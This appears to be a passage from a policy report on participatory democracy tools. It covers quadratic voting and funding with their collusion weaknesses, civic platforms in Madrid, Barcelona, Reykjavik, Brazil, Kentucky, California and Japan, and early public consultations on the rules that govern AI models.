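Across all five methods, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which would undo about two and a half years of the average US increase. Part of this came from people feeling cooler toward their own party. Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other side or knowledge of the news. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

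The results are less encouraging for ranking by cross-group agreement than the overall figure suggests. Diverse Approval, the method closest to the principle behind Community Notes, had no clear effect on polarization by itself. It also reduced the time people spent on X, whereas the five methods together increased it by about 20 seconds a day. The two methods labeled "bridging" rank posts by tone, and a polite post can still be acceptable to only one party. Diverse Approval used a language model to predict what average Republicans and Democrats would like, instead of ratings from real people on both sides. The experiment did not test the proposal's community labels or subscriptions.

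Stray and colleagues expect the effect would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed. Their extension worked only on desktop computers, and the people writing the posts had no reason to adapt. If a platform adopted such a ranking, politicians and influencers might write more constructively to reach a wider audience. They might also learn to imitate whatever the ranking rewards, as they already do with rankings based on engagement.

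## Quadratic voting and quadratic funding in use

Polis and Community Notes can show whether people agree, but not how much they care. Quadratic voting and quadratic funding are designed to measure that too. In quadratic voting, people spend a budget of credits on extra votes for the issues they care about most, and each extra vote takes more credits than the last. In quadratic funding, people donate to projects, and a sponsor adds the most money to projects with many donors. Economists have proved that both methods work well under certain assumptions, which fail when people coordinate or when one person poses as several.

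### Why votes cost their square

A person who casts v votes on an issue pays v² credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9, so the third vote alone costs 5. After v votes, one more costs roughly 2v credits, in proportion to the number already bought.

Suppose a town votes on whether to allow a concert hall, and credits cost money. Let u be what the result is worth to a resident, and p the chance that one more vote decides it. That vote is worth p × u to her, so she buys votes until the next one costs as much as it is worth:

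2v = p × u, and therefore v = p × u / 2

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose the hall would cost 2,000 residents $10 each in lost quiet and give 1,000 others enjoyment worth $30 each. In an ordinary vote, residents would reject it by two to one, although the gains exceed the losses by $10,000. If p is 0.02, each opponent buys 0.1 votes and each supporter buys 0.3, so the hall wins by 300 votes to 200.

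*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) notes that the square is the only cost function that makes votes proportional to values. At a fixed price per vote, a resident would buy either no votes or as many as she could afford. If v votes cost v³, someone who cared four times as much would buy only twice as many votes.

The argument assumes that voters act independently, that they all have the same chance of being decisive, and that credits have some value outside the vote. The second assumption is not strictly true even in theory, because someone who buys a large block of votes changes that chance. But *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* shows that the results approach efficiency as the number of voters grows.

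Most real trials give everyone the same number of free credits, so that the rich cannot buy more influence. With 100 credits, a person can cast 10 votes on one issue or 5 on each of four. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes this as the most likely form in practice, but reports that nobody had formally analyzed it.

Free credits are worth nothing outside the vote, so voters have no reason to save any. If a woman values two issues at $600 and $800, she does best by casting 6 votes on the first and 8 on the second, which uses up her 100 credits. A neighbor who values them at $6 and $8 casts the same votes. Votes cast with free credits therefore show which issues on the ballot a voter cares about most, but not whether she cares more than her neighbor does. The chance that a vote is decisive also differs from issue to issue, so a shrewd voter spends nothing on a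 proposal that is certain to pass.

### How the matching rule works

Donations usually raise too little money for things that many people share. Suppose each extra dollar spent on a park benefits each of 100 neighbors by five cents. The dollar does $5 worth of good, but the neighbor who gave it receives only five cents of that benefit, so a self-interested neighbor gives nothing.

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed that a sponsor add to the donations (c₁, c₂ and so on) until the project has:

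Funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)²

A hundred gifts of $1 yield $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. Ten gifts of $10 yield $1,000. A single gift of $100 gets no match, because a project with only one supporter is much like a private purchase.

The match changes what a donor gets for her money. When she gives slightly more, the project's funding rises by that amount multiplied by the sum of all the square roots and divided by the square root of her own gift. With 100 equal donors the multiplier is 100, so another dollar from her is worth 100 × 5 cents, or $5, to her personally. She keeps giving until another dollar is worth only a dollar to her. At that point:

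Her benefit from one more dollar of funding = √(her gift) / (√c₁ + √c₂ + √c₃ + …)

The right-hand sides for all the donors add up to 1. Donations therefore stop when another dollar for the park would do one dollar's worth of good in total, which is the ideal level of funding.

This proof assumes a sponsor with unlimited money. For a limited budget, Buterin and colleagues suggest adding α times the amount given by the quadratic formula to 1 − α times the plain donations. If α is 0.1, the hundred gifts of $1 yield 0.1 × $10,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $1,090. Every widely supported project then gets less than the ideal amount, and funding stops when another dollar would still do about $10 worth of good. But the shortfall is about equally severe for all such projects, so the rule still divides the sponsor's money sensibly among them.

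### Fake donors and real friends

The formula treats one donor with a hundred accounts as a hundred donors. Buterin and colleagues describe a woman who poses as 20 people when α is 0.1. If she gives $1 from each account to her own project, she pays $20 and the quadratic part of the formula returns $40. They leave out the linear part, which returns another $18, so she nearly triples her money. They also calculate that a fraudster needs more than ten identities to make a profit, but under their full formula two are enough. A fraudster who gives $1,000 from each of two accounts gets back $2,200, and can profit more by giving more until the sponsor's money runs out.

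Real people can do the same thing by agreement. Suppose 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project and share the $1 million that the quadratic part pays out. Each makes a profit of $9,000. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801, which is $801 more than she would have made by contributing. Buterin and colleagues therefore expect such groups to fall apart unless the members can monitor one another. On a public blockchain they can, because anyone can see which accounts donated.

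In a milder form of collusion, described in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020), two project owners each split their money equally between their own project and the other's. If each has $1,000, each project receives (√500 + √500)² = $2,000. An owner whose partner does not return the favor loses $500, but projects on the funding platform Gitcoin can enter every round, so a partner who cheats once may get no help the next time. This collusion is hard to tell from friendship, because two programmers who honestly admire each other's work would produce the same pattern of donations. Buterin and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that their rule is meant to build communities but works only if the donors do not already have close ties.

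Voters can also gain votes by agreeing to support each other's projects. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes two voters who each have 100 credits and care about different projects. Acting separately, each could give their own project 10 votes. If both spend 50 credits on each project, each project gets about 14 votes, √2 times as many. By the same calculation, 25 allies with 25 projects could multiply their votes by five.

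Fake accounts do even more damage where people vote with money. Some crypto organizations give members one vote per token, while quadratic voting would give each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) replayed past votes at five of these organizations to estimate what it would cost to outvote everyone else. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who split tokens among many accounts would need an average of $6,400 at Compound and $74,900 at Uniswap. With one vote per token, the attack would cost about 1,800 times as much at Compound and 4,000 times as much at Uniswap. The estimates assume that honest members would not turn out in larger numbers to stop the attack, but the gap is so wide that extra turnout might not matter much.

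Charging for accounts gives only limited protection against an attacker who opens many of them. If an account costs $1 to open, the attacker does best to put $1 in each and pays $2 per vote. If it costs $100, she does best to put $100 in each and gets ten votes for $200, or $20 per vote. A hundredfold increase in the fee therefore raises the price of a vote only tenfold. She can also keep buying votes at the same price by opening more accounts, which defeats the purpose of making each additional vote cost more.

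### Giving less weight to people who vote alike

Identity checks can stop fake accounts but not collusion between real people, so other fixes give less weight to the votes or contributions of people who act alike. This also fits the philosophy of plurality, under which institutions should take account of connections between people.

Buterin describes the version that Weyl and Tang prefer, which would give a group of N people who vote alike only √N votes, so a bloc of 100 would count as 10. The reason is that when 10,000 people vote independently, most of their votes cancel out and the typical margin is only about 100 votes, the square root of 10,000, while a bloc of 10,000 has a far greater effect. But someone has to decide who belongs to a bloc. Buterin expects that if officials judged this from social media posts, people would write posts to look independent, or have bots do it.

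His own method is to look for the evidence in the votes and donations. For two donors, the funding formula expands to c₁ + c₂ + 2√(c₁c₂). The first two terms are the donors' own money, and the last is the match generated by the pair. A hundred donors of $1 form 4,950 pairs, and each pair brings in $2, for a total match of $9,900. Pairwise matching limits how much each pair can bring in across all projects, so two people who support all the same projects must divide one allowance among those projects.

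Buterin applies the same idea to voting in an example with five voters. On issue C, Alice, Bob and Charlie vote yes while David and Eve vote no, so yes would normally win by three to two. Under his rule, each pair of voters has one vote, which is divided equally among the issues on which the two agree. David and Eve agree only on C, so their whole vote counts as a no on that issue. The other three agree on almost everything. If Alice and Bob agree on four issues, and Charlie agrees with each of them on three, their pairs contribute 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 11/12 of a vote for yes, and the no side wins by 1 to 11/12.

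This greatly weakens an attacker whose accounts all vote the same way, but does not stop the attack. Ten fake accounts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so ten times as many accounts could still extract 110 times as much in matching funds. Buterin would like the gain to grow no faster than the number of accounts, but he considers this an open research problem.

A political objection is harder to answer with mathematics. Alice, Bob and Charlie may agree because they share a damp building and the same complaints about the landlord. The rule treats them as if one person controlled all three, and lets two people outvote them. Buterin is fairly comfortable with this because he thinks many people with identical beliefs and sources of information might as well be one person. The tenants would probably disagree, and groups that vote together because others mistreat them have the most to lose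 from the rule.

*Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) reports a test of CO-QF, a related funding rule, on a crowdfunding platform and explains how to adapt it to voting. If people's credits count as donations, the vote total in quadratic voting is the square root of the funding that the quadratic formula would give. Two voters who spend 9 and 16 credits cast 3 + 4 = 7 votes, and the funding formula gives 7² = 49. Any improvement to the funding rule can therefore carry over to voting.

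### Five years in the Colorado legislature

Colorado's legislature ran the longest political trial of quadratic voting. Each spring, its members have far more spending bills than they can pay for. In 2018 Chris Hansen, a Democratic representative, gave each of his party's House members 15 votes for their 15 favorite bills. This produced what he called "this big blob" of bills with similar totals. A friend put him in touch with Weyl, and in 2019 the House Democrats tried quadratic voting instead. The Colorado Sun reported that more than 100 bills, costing over $120 million in total, were competing for $40 million. Each member had 100 credits, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block ‘quadratic voting’ by legislative Democrats* (2023).

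A bill on equal pay for women came first. Hansen thought the poll gave a clearer picture of his colleagues' priorities, but he said that many of the bills would undoubtedly have received money under any procedure, and party leaders still decided much of the final list. A bill to legalize sports betting ranked low, probably because members knew it would get funding anyway and saved their credits. Senate Democrats ranked their favorite bills that year instead, which their appropriations chair, Rachel Zenzinger, considered more straightforward. The results don't show which method chose better, because the two chambers used them on different lists.

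RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes further polls each spring from 2021 to 2023, including one by Senate Republicans in 2022. State agencies also tried the method. A task force of ten public and private agencies used it on 19 proposals and found strong support for a new behavioral health agency, which the governor then endorsed. RadicalxChange supplied the software, so its praise for the polls is not independent, but it admits that the governor's office did not adopt some of the agencies' results.

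The legislature's experiment ended because the ballots were secret. RadicalxChange sent legislators only the totals and deleted the individual ballots. A conservative group and a Colorado resident sued, and in January 2024 Judge David Goldberg ruled in Denver District Court's *Order Re* (2024) that this secrecy violated the state's open meetings law, because the polls helped decide which bills moved forward and the public had a right to know how its representatives had voted. He called quadratic voting "a useful tool" and allowed the legislature to continue using it if the votes were public.

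In April 2024, Democrats in the Colorado legislature replaced quadratic voting with a Google form on which they chose a limited number of priorities from more than 200 proposals. They published every member's answers, according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024). RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in the Colorado State Legislature* dates the quadratic voting project from 2019 to 2023.

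The ruling exposed a conflict between secrecy and accountability. Hansen valued secret ballots because they protected members from lobbying, and secrecy also makes it harder for allies to check whether everyone has kept a bargain. But representatives, unlike private citizens, owe the public an account of their votes, so quadratic voting with secret ballots is easier to justify for citizens than for legislators.

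### A public contest and survey experiments

Since 2019, citizens have used quadratic voting to help choose among the entries in Taiwan's Presidential Hackathon, where teams compete with ideas for improving public services. Each voter gets 99 points, one short of the 100 needed for ten votes on a favorite project. Nine votes take 81 points, which leaves 18. Four votes for a second project take 16, and the last two points are enough for one vote each on two more. Tang has often said that this encourages people to look beyond the project they came to support. The winning teams receive no prize money, only a promise that the government will put their ideas into practice. The voters are choosing between proposals that most people would welcome, so the contest does not test how well the method works in a bitter dispute.

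Researchers have also tried quadratic voting in opinion surveys. On an ordinary rating scale, a respondent can mark every issue as extremely important, whereas quadratic voting gives her a fixed budget of credits, so she has to choose. *Quadratic Voting in the Wild* (Quarfoot and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned people to one of the two formats and found that quadratic voting gave a clearer picture of those with the strongest views. A company that promoted the method had designed the questionnaires. *Who Cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) compared survey answers with people's willingness to act on an issue, such as by donating money, and also found an advantage for quadratic voting. These experiments are the best evidence that quadratic voting measures how strongly people feel. But respondents to an anonymous survey gain nothing by colluding, so the results do not show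 that it would work as well when money or power is at stake.

### Gitcoin's changing methods

Gitcoin has run the longest trial of quadratic funding, using it since 2019 to pay for open-source software, much of it related to Ethereum. Gitcoin distributed tens of millions of dollars in its first 23 rounds.

Money on this scale attracts fraud, and Gitcoin has responded mainly by checking identities. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) describes Gitcoin Passport, which asks users to connect social media accounts and commit some tokens to show that they are separate people. The survey concludes that Gitcoin gave up some decentralization to make its voting rule work, since a management team also decides which proposals to list. The method, however, is meant to let a community distribute money without a central judge.

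By late 2025 the checks had become more elaborate. Giveth, a donation platform, ran two of Gitcoin's quadratic rounds that autumn. According to Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results*, only gifts of more than $1 from donors with a sufficiently high Passport score counted toward the match. The public had five days to examine the results before Giveth paid anyone. Other sponsors limit how much a successful fraud could earn. Giveth's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* describes a round in which no project could receive more than 7 percent of a matching pool worth about $80,000, or roughly $5,600.

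Gitcoin now relies less on quadratic funding. In a 2025 round that distributed $1.4 million, Gitcoin still used it for 235 of the 265 projects in the main program. The other 30 received retroactive funding, which rewards work that has already proved useful. In the next round, which distributed over $1.8 million in October and November 2025, Gitcoin let the organizers in each of six fields choose their own method. The options included quadratic funding and MACI, a system that encrypts votes so that people cannot prove to a briber how they voted.

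Gitcoin has also become smaller. It dissolved its Grants Lab in mid-2025, and its members approved a budget request of about $1.05 million for 2026, according to Gitcoin. In the budget discussion, an early leader credited quadratic funding with "$70m in outcomes" and proposed about a dozen small experiments to find an idea that could do for 2026 what quadratic funding had done for 2021. Gitcoin still uses quadratic funding in 2026, but some of the people who made it popular there are looking for a successor.

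### AI rules and defensive technology

None of these deployments produced a rule for AI. Colorado legislators ranked spending bills, and Gitcoin donors chose software projects. Gitcoin comes closest to funding defensive technology, because open-source tools can make computer systems more secure, but its rounds allocate money by a project's popularity among donors, not by how much protection it provides. People who benefit from a security fix without hearing about it will not donate, so their benefit does not increase its funding.

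Colorado legislators used quadratic voting on a bill for a defensive technology, a network of cameras to detect wildfires early. The bill ranked low in a secret survey of the House and died year after year without a public vote there. Because RadicalxChange had deleted the ballots, KUNC found it difficult to learn who had opposed the bill or why.

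## Digital democracy platforms outside Taiwan

The Colorado legislators who ranked bills with quadratic voting also had the power to decide on them. A government that asks the public for advice has to decide what it will commit to doing in response. vTaiwan probably declined partly because the government had no legal obligation to act on its results. Governments and parties elsewhere have promised participants anything from a share of the city budget to a published report, and the results give some idea of how much these promises matter.

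| Deployment | Subject | Who could take part | What officials promised | New government since? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better Reykjavik (from 2010) | Ideas for the city, neighborhood projects | Residents | To consider the most popular ideas and pay for winning projects | Yes, several mayors |
| Decide Madrid (from 2015) | City policies, part of the city budget | Residents aged 16 and over | To hold votes on well-supported proposals and pay for winning projects | Yes, in 2019 |
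| Decidim Barcelona (from 2016) | The city's four-year plan, later many other subjects | Anyone who registered | To answer proposals | Yes, in 2023 |
| Brazil's participatory plan (2023) | The federal government's four-year plan | Citizens with a government login | To consider popular proposals | No |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky (2025) | The next 25 years | Anyone who lives, works or spends time in the county | To take the results into account | No |
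| Engaged California (from 2025) | Fire recovery, state efficiency, AI | Fire survivors, then state employees, then all residents | To review the ideas and publish a report | New governor in January 2027 |
| Broad listening in Japan (from 2024) | Tokyo's plan for 2050, a party's platform | Anyone | To consider comments | No |

Participants in all these cases volunteered, as in Taiwan's Uber consultation, so the results describe them and may not represent the wider public. Most platforms run on free, open-source software. Governments spend more on the staff who read proposals, check whether they are legal and reply to them, but rarely publish that cost separately.

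### Madrid's petitions and Madrid's budget

Decide Madrid opened in September 2015, a few months after Manuela Carmena's left-wing city government took office. Residents could propose any policy or compete for money the city had set aside.

The policy proposals worked like petitions. According to People Powered's *Spotlight*, a proposal with at least 26,000 supporters, about 1 percent of registered voters, went to a "binding public poll". Residents could vote by mail, online or at a polling station. A proposal that won did not automatically become law, because the council kept the final decision. The OECD describes a further 30-day study, in which the council examined matters such as whether the proposal was legal and within the city's powers.

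Residents submitted about 28,000 proposals to Decide Madrid, but only two collected enough support for a vote. Both won easily in February 2017. One called for a single ticket for all public transport, which needed the agreement of a regional body that the city did not control. The other called for a program to make Madrid more sustainable. The GovLab's *Learning from Decide Madrid* (2022), an evaluation that the city commissioned, found that only one proposal had become policy.

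The threshold explains much of this. The platform had nearly 400,000 registered users after three years. If each of them had supported ten proposals, the average proposal would have had about 140 supporters, less than 1 percent of the number required. Only a proposal backed by an organized campaign could reach the threshold, and anyone able to run such a campaign could also have lobbied the council directly.

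The participatory budget did far better. The city offered €60 million in 2016 and €100 million in each of the next two years. Over the three years, 845 of 11,722 proposals won funding, or about one in 14. The number of participants doubled from 45,533 to 91,032, which was still only about 3 percent of the city's population. Funded projects could still run late.

The GovLab found from users' own data that fewer than 6 percent were under 30, and suggested that the lack of results from the proposals may have been one reason so few young people took part. Democracy Technologies reports that many participants felt the city ignored their contributions, even when a proposal had reached the threshold. Only the participatory budget had an established way to follow what happened to an idea. People who used the other features often didn't know whether anyone had considered their idea or why it had failed.

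In 2019 a conservative coalition replaced Carmena's government. The new government kept Decide Madrid and later asked the GovLab to evaluate it, but Democracy Technologies reports that the budget resources were halved, which left residents with less to decide.

### Barcelona and Reykjavik

Barcelona's city government, led by the former housing activist Ada Colau, opened an online platform called Decidim in February 2016 to help write the city's plan for the next four years. The city combined online proposals with more than 400 public meetings. The process produced nearly 11,000 proposals, and the city accepted roughly seven in ten.

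Barcelona and Madrid counted different things, so their very different rates are not directly comparable. In Madrid, a proposal had to compete with thousands of others to reach a high threshold. In Barcelona, officials could accept a proposal by finding a place for it in a broad plan, which probably already included some of what residents asked for. A better reason to value Barcelona's process is that officials had to explain why they rejected a proposal, and residents could follow accepted ones online as the city carried them out.

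Decidim remained in use after Colau lost office to the Socialist Jaume Collboni in 2023. This was a weak test of its durability, because Collboni's party had governed in coalition with hers. Hundreds of governments and organizations outside Barcelona have also used the software, so it no longer relies on one mayor's support.

The Citizens Foundation, a nonprofit, opened Better Reykjavik just before the 2010 city election, and the comedian Jón Gnarr, who became mayor, encouraged residents to use it. Participants list points for and against each idea in separate columns and vote on the points. As on Polis, they cannot reply directly to someone they disagree with. The council agreed to consider the most popular ideas regularly. Since 2012, residents have also voted on small neighborhood projects, such as playgrounds and footpaths, for which the city sets aside money in advance.

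About 16 percent of eligible Reykjavik residents voted on the neighborhood projects in 2021, well below the turnout in a city election but several times the share that took part in Madrid's budget. Reykjavik is much smaller than Madrid, and residents can see the finished projects they voted for, such as playgrounds. The platform has continued under several mayors since Gnarr stepped down in 2014.

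### Brazil's national plan

Brazil has tried participation on a much larger scale. The constitution requires each federal government to write a four-year plan, and in 2023 the government of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva asked the public to help set the plan's priorities. It used a version of Decidim and held public meetings in every state. By the government's count, about 1.4 million people took part over roughly two months. They submitted 8,254 proposals and cast about 1.5 million votes.

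These numbers work out to hardly more than one vote per person, although each participant could support several proposals and several government programs. Most people seem to have come to support one cause and then left. That favors organized groups, such as professions that want better pay, because they can send their members a link to the right page. Polis participants, by contrast, usually vote on many statements they had never thought about. The 1.4 million participants are a large group, but they make up about 0.7 percent of the population.

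The government reported that it had incorporated about three quarters of the proposals into the plan. As in Barcelona, this is weaker evidence of public influence than it sounds, because the plan's broad programs can absorb many specific requests. Congress also had to approve the plan, and each program's funding still depends on annual budgets. Lula remained president throughout, so no new government has yet had to decide whether to repeat the exercise.

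### Bowling Green, Kentucky

In early 2025 Warren County, Kentucky, which includes the city of Bowling Green, asked people what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years. Apolitical, a network for public officials, reports that the county worked with a local consultancy, Google's technology incubator Jigsaw and the nonprofit behind Polis. Participants voted on one another's ideas in Polis, and a Google AI tool then grouped and summarized the results.

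Over 33 days, 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times, according to the public report *We Asked. You answered*. The average participant cast about 131 votes, nearly five times as many as in the Uber consultation, but had far more to vote on. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports 3,940 different ideas, so the average participant voted on only about 3 percent of them, and the average idea received about 260 votes.

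The turnout was equivalent to one in 20 of the county's roughly 150,000 residents, which is high for a local consultation. Google compares it to one in ten residents of Bowling Green, but this is less fair because the county had invited everyone who lives, works or spends time there. Google also says the AI tool saved an average of 28 days of work, and that 83 percent of surveyed residents expected the AI-written report to lead to a better plan. Google supplies the tool and is the source of both figures, and the survey didn't measure whether the plan improved.

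The county acted on the results, though slowly. Eight volunteer groups, on subjects such as housing and public health, had started meeting before the online conversation. They combined the public's ideas with their own and wrote recommendations. The consultancy merged these into nine priorities, which the groups presented to the county's governing body on April 30, 2026 (BG 2050 Initiative, *BG2050 Strategic Plan*, 2026).

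One of the nine priorities includes developing the riverfront. A year earlier, the county's leader, Doug Gorman, had told the Bowling Green Daily News that this idea had "over 80% positive feedback" (*What Could BG Be?*). The match is encouraging, but it does not show that the public put the riverfront on the agenda, because local leaders had been discussing the county's growth since a workshop in 2023. Other priorities, such as telling the region's story with "oneness", are too vague to judge later whether the county achieved them. Each recommendation in the plan still needs an official body to adopt and fund it. The volunteers seem aware of this, since their last priority is a series of five-year plans with measurable targets.

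The project has had a clearer effect outside Kentucky. It inspired We the People, a national conversation about America's future among roughly 2,500 people. PBS quotes the pollster Scott Rasmussen, who says he chose five people at random from each congressional district and balanced the group by age, race, party and education. This selection method corrects the main weakness of the original project, in which participants were self-selected.

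### Engaged California

Engaged California, which the state launched in February 2025, is the most ambitious program in the United States. It also has the most explicit guidance from Taiwan, since Tang is one of its advisers. The state has used it on three subjects since the launch.

The first was recovery from the fires that had destroyed parts of Los Angeles that January. Survivors submitted 1,289 comments. Experts and community leaders turned these into 19 policy options with the help of generative AI, and survivors then voted on them. Engaged California's *LA aligns on recovery plans* says the state invited more than 3,000 people and received 3,977 votes. It doesn't give the number of participants, but the votes average about 209 per option.

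Burying power lines ranked first, with 92 percent average support, followed by better water supplies for firefighters. People from the two main fire zones ranked their top needs in the same order. However, the five winning options were listed without prices. Burying cables is very expensive, and electricity customers usually pay for it, so support might have been lower if participants had been told about the effect on their bills.

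In California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*, the state says that government agencies and utilities have begun "responding with concrete actions". Many of these actions came too early to be responses to the vote. In March 2025, the month the first comments arrived, the governor signed his order to speed up the burying of power lines. In July, California Governor's Office (2025) already listed a mortgage relief fund and an AI tool for building permits as actions taken, and the state credited both again in its final account. Acting early after a disaster was right, but it means the list mostly shows that residents and officials wanted similar things.

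Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, praised the pilot for reaching survivors quickly and keeping the discussion civil, but thought short written exchanges were usually too shallow for difficult trade-offs. He recommended random selection, paying participants and publishing records of how officials used participants' advice. Because he is a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, which is a partner in the program, his criticisms are more telling than his praise.

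The second round asked state employees how to make government more efficient. The state employs more than 247,000 people, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation, and nearly 1,500 of them, about 0.6 percent, took part. They suggested more than 2,600 ideas. After collecting them, the state found that it had no agreed way to assess them. *Turning Engaged California ideas into future state projects* describes how Thai, Vang, Yan and other state employees on a fellowship built a method that scores ideas by their public value and how hard they would be to carry out. The one project to follow so far updates documents in an office that helps small businesses and disabled veterans sell to the state.

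The third round is the most relevant to AI policy. Any resident could answer questions about AI and work between May 7 and July 2, 2026, according to Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026). The state then held small online discussions. The California Office of Data and Innovation chose the participants by lottery from people who had already answered and said they were interested. The lottery was fair to these volunteers but could not make them representative of the public. Engaged California's *What we heard* gives a total of over 2,700 people, in a state of about 39 million. Taiwan's assembly on AI was much smaller, but its random invitations make it a better guide to what the wider public thought.

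Governor Gavin Newsom announced the results on October 13. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) lists the themes with the most support: holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use. Newsom's office said the recommendations would "help guide policy decisions" and add to a framework that includes SB 53, the state's law on transparency from developers of the most advanced AI. But Newsom had signed SB 53 in 2025, months before the questions opened. The legislature had also finished its work for 2026 by the time the report came out, so the earliest laws the report could influence are those of 2027.

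By then California will have a new governor, Xavier Becerra, whom voters elected in November 2026 (La, 2026, *What happened in California's election while you were sleeping*). A law enacted in September makes Engaged California a permanent program from January 1, 2027, and its sponsor wanted the program to continue "across administrations". The bill had support from both parties in committee, and California State Assembly's *AB 2103* (2026) lists no opponents. According to the analysis, the office that runs the program is expected to absorb its own costs, but the extra work could plausibly cost other agencies more than $150,000 a year.

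The law requires the office to maintain the platform, but to hold deliberations only if the legislature funds them. Private donors may contribute but cannot choose the subjects or take part. Officials may reject all of the participants' recommendations, but a yearly report must cover whether the state carried out earlier recommendations and whether they helped with the problem, according to CalMatters' *AB 2103* (2026). Such a rule would have required the state to identify which of its actions in Los Angeles came after the vote.

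### Broad listening in Japan

In broad listening, software collects comments from many people, and a language model groups them into a map of opinions that politicians or officials can read. Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and science fiction writer, made the method known in Japan when he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024. His team mapped what people were saying online, published his platform on a code-sharing website, and accepted dozens of changes that the public proposed. An AI version of Anno answered questions on YouTube. He came fifth with about 155,000 votes, a good result for an unknown independent.

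The government of Yuriko Koike, who won the election, used broad listening for Tokyo's 2050 long-term strategy. It analyzed more than 20,000 comments with help from GovTech Tokyo, a technology agency that had taken Anno on as an adviser. A broad listening map shows which subjects people raised and the words they used. Unlike Polis, it does not show how many other residents would agree, because nobody votes on the comments. Officials can learn a lot from the map but remain completely free to choose what to adopt.

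Anno then founded a party, Team Mirai ("mirai" means "future"), and won a seat in the upper house of parliament in July 2025. The party won 11 seats in the 2026 lower house election, according to 조's interview with Anno for HuffPost Korea, *일본 정당 팀미라이 대표 안노 타카히로* (2026). No other deployment outside Taiwan has given its builders so much formal power.

Team Mirai holds only 11 of the 465 seats in the lower house, where introducing a bill takes the support of at least 20 members, so it can't introduce one without allies. Its tools let people suggest changes to its platform, read plain explanations of bills and see how the party spends its money. So far they have changed how the party works more than they have changed the law. Voters may have supported the party more for its policies or its leader than for its software.

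A party can keep using its digital tools after losing an election, which gives it an advantage over a government platform like Decide Madrid, whose budget depended on who won. A party also has a reason to listen, since people who feel ignored can vote for someone else.

### How much a promise matters

The easiest results to trace came from the budgets in Madrid and Reykjavik, where officials had committed money before anyone voted. Where officials promised only to consider ideas, as in Bowling Green and California, it is hard to name a decision that the public changed. Madrid offers the best comparison because the same residents used the same website under the same government to make both budget and policy proposals. Hundreds of the budget proposals won money, while one policy proposal was adopted.

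Public support does not seem to be enough when lawmakers haven't committed to acting on the result. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, a council of 25 citizens drafted a new constitution and took comments on it online. In a 2012 advisory referendum, two thirds of voters wanted the draft to be the basis of a new constitution. Parliament, which had the final say, never adopted it.

Even so, the commitment may not explain the difference. Madrid's budget proposals also faced a lower bar, and they had to be things the city could build, while a policy proposal could ask for anything. Politicians are also more willing to bind themselves when little is at stake, and the participatory budget was about 2 percent of Madrid's spending at its peak. If officials make firm promises mainly about easy projects such as playgrounds, firm promises will appear to work better even if the firmness has no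 effect. A new footpath is also easier to notice than a paragraph that an official rewrote after reading the comments, so the consultations may have had more influence than the record shows.

Seven deployments, plus Iceland and vTaiwan, are not enough to separate these explanations. They are also among the best-known cases, and few evaluations cover platforms that closed after a year. These cases suggest that a commitment made in advance probably helps participants get results, but they offer less support for the idea that it keeps a platform running. All three European platforms survived a change of government, including Barcelona's, whose original promise was mainly to answer people. All three had paid staff and regular work to do, which vTaiwan lacked.

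California will soon provide evidence on a weaker commitment, under which the state must report each year but need not act on recommendations. If the reports show that it carried out recommendations it had not already planned, publicity may be enough to move officials. If they list the same sort of actions as the Los Angeles report, future participants would do better to ask for a budget.

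## Public input into the rules of AI models

California asked its residents what the state should do about AI. Since 2023, AI companies have also asked members of the public how their models should behave. The companies write rules for their models and train the models to follow them. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and OpenAI calls its own the Model Spec. A change to either document can affect a very large number of users without any legislature voting on it.

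### The alignment assemblies of 2023

In February 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit founded by Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, began holding public consultations on AI that it called alignment assemblies. They aimed to involve the public in deciding what AI for the public good would mean, according to Democracy Technologies' *Can Alignment Assemblies Bring Democracy to Silicon Valley*. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* lists five consultations for 2023.

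| Partner or participants | Question | Planned use of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| People at the White House's Summit for Democracy | How will generative AI affect democracy? | None named |
| OpenAI | Which risks of language models does the US public want to measure and reduce? | Model tests, release criteria, standards and regulation |
| MODA | How should Taiwan's government respond to generative AI? | A government ideas contest, then policy over the next year |
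| Anthropic | What principles should AI follow? | Training a model |
| Creative Commons | How should the foundation respond when AI companies train on works under its licenses? | The foundation's own policy |

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) joined in May 2023. It said in *The Ministry of Digital Affairs has Partnered with the International Organization* (2023) that it wanted to build public consensus on the needs and risks that AI creates. Its consultation adapted the vTaiwan process and covered copyright, payment for creators, bias and public services. The ministry later held its 2024 assembly, but it is hard to connect any Taiwanese AI rule to the answers collected in 2023.

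OpenAI's consultation took place in June with about 1,000 Americans. Tang described it in a speech archived on SayIt, a website of Tang's public conversations. Participants used All Our Ideas, a tool that shows people two statements at a time so they can pick the one that matters more. Their ranking then set the agenda for an online discussion. A company can use a ranking of worries to choose what to test, but it still decides how well a model has to do before release.

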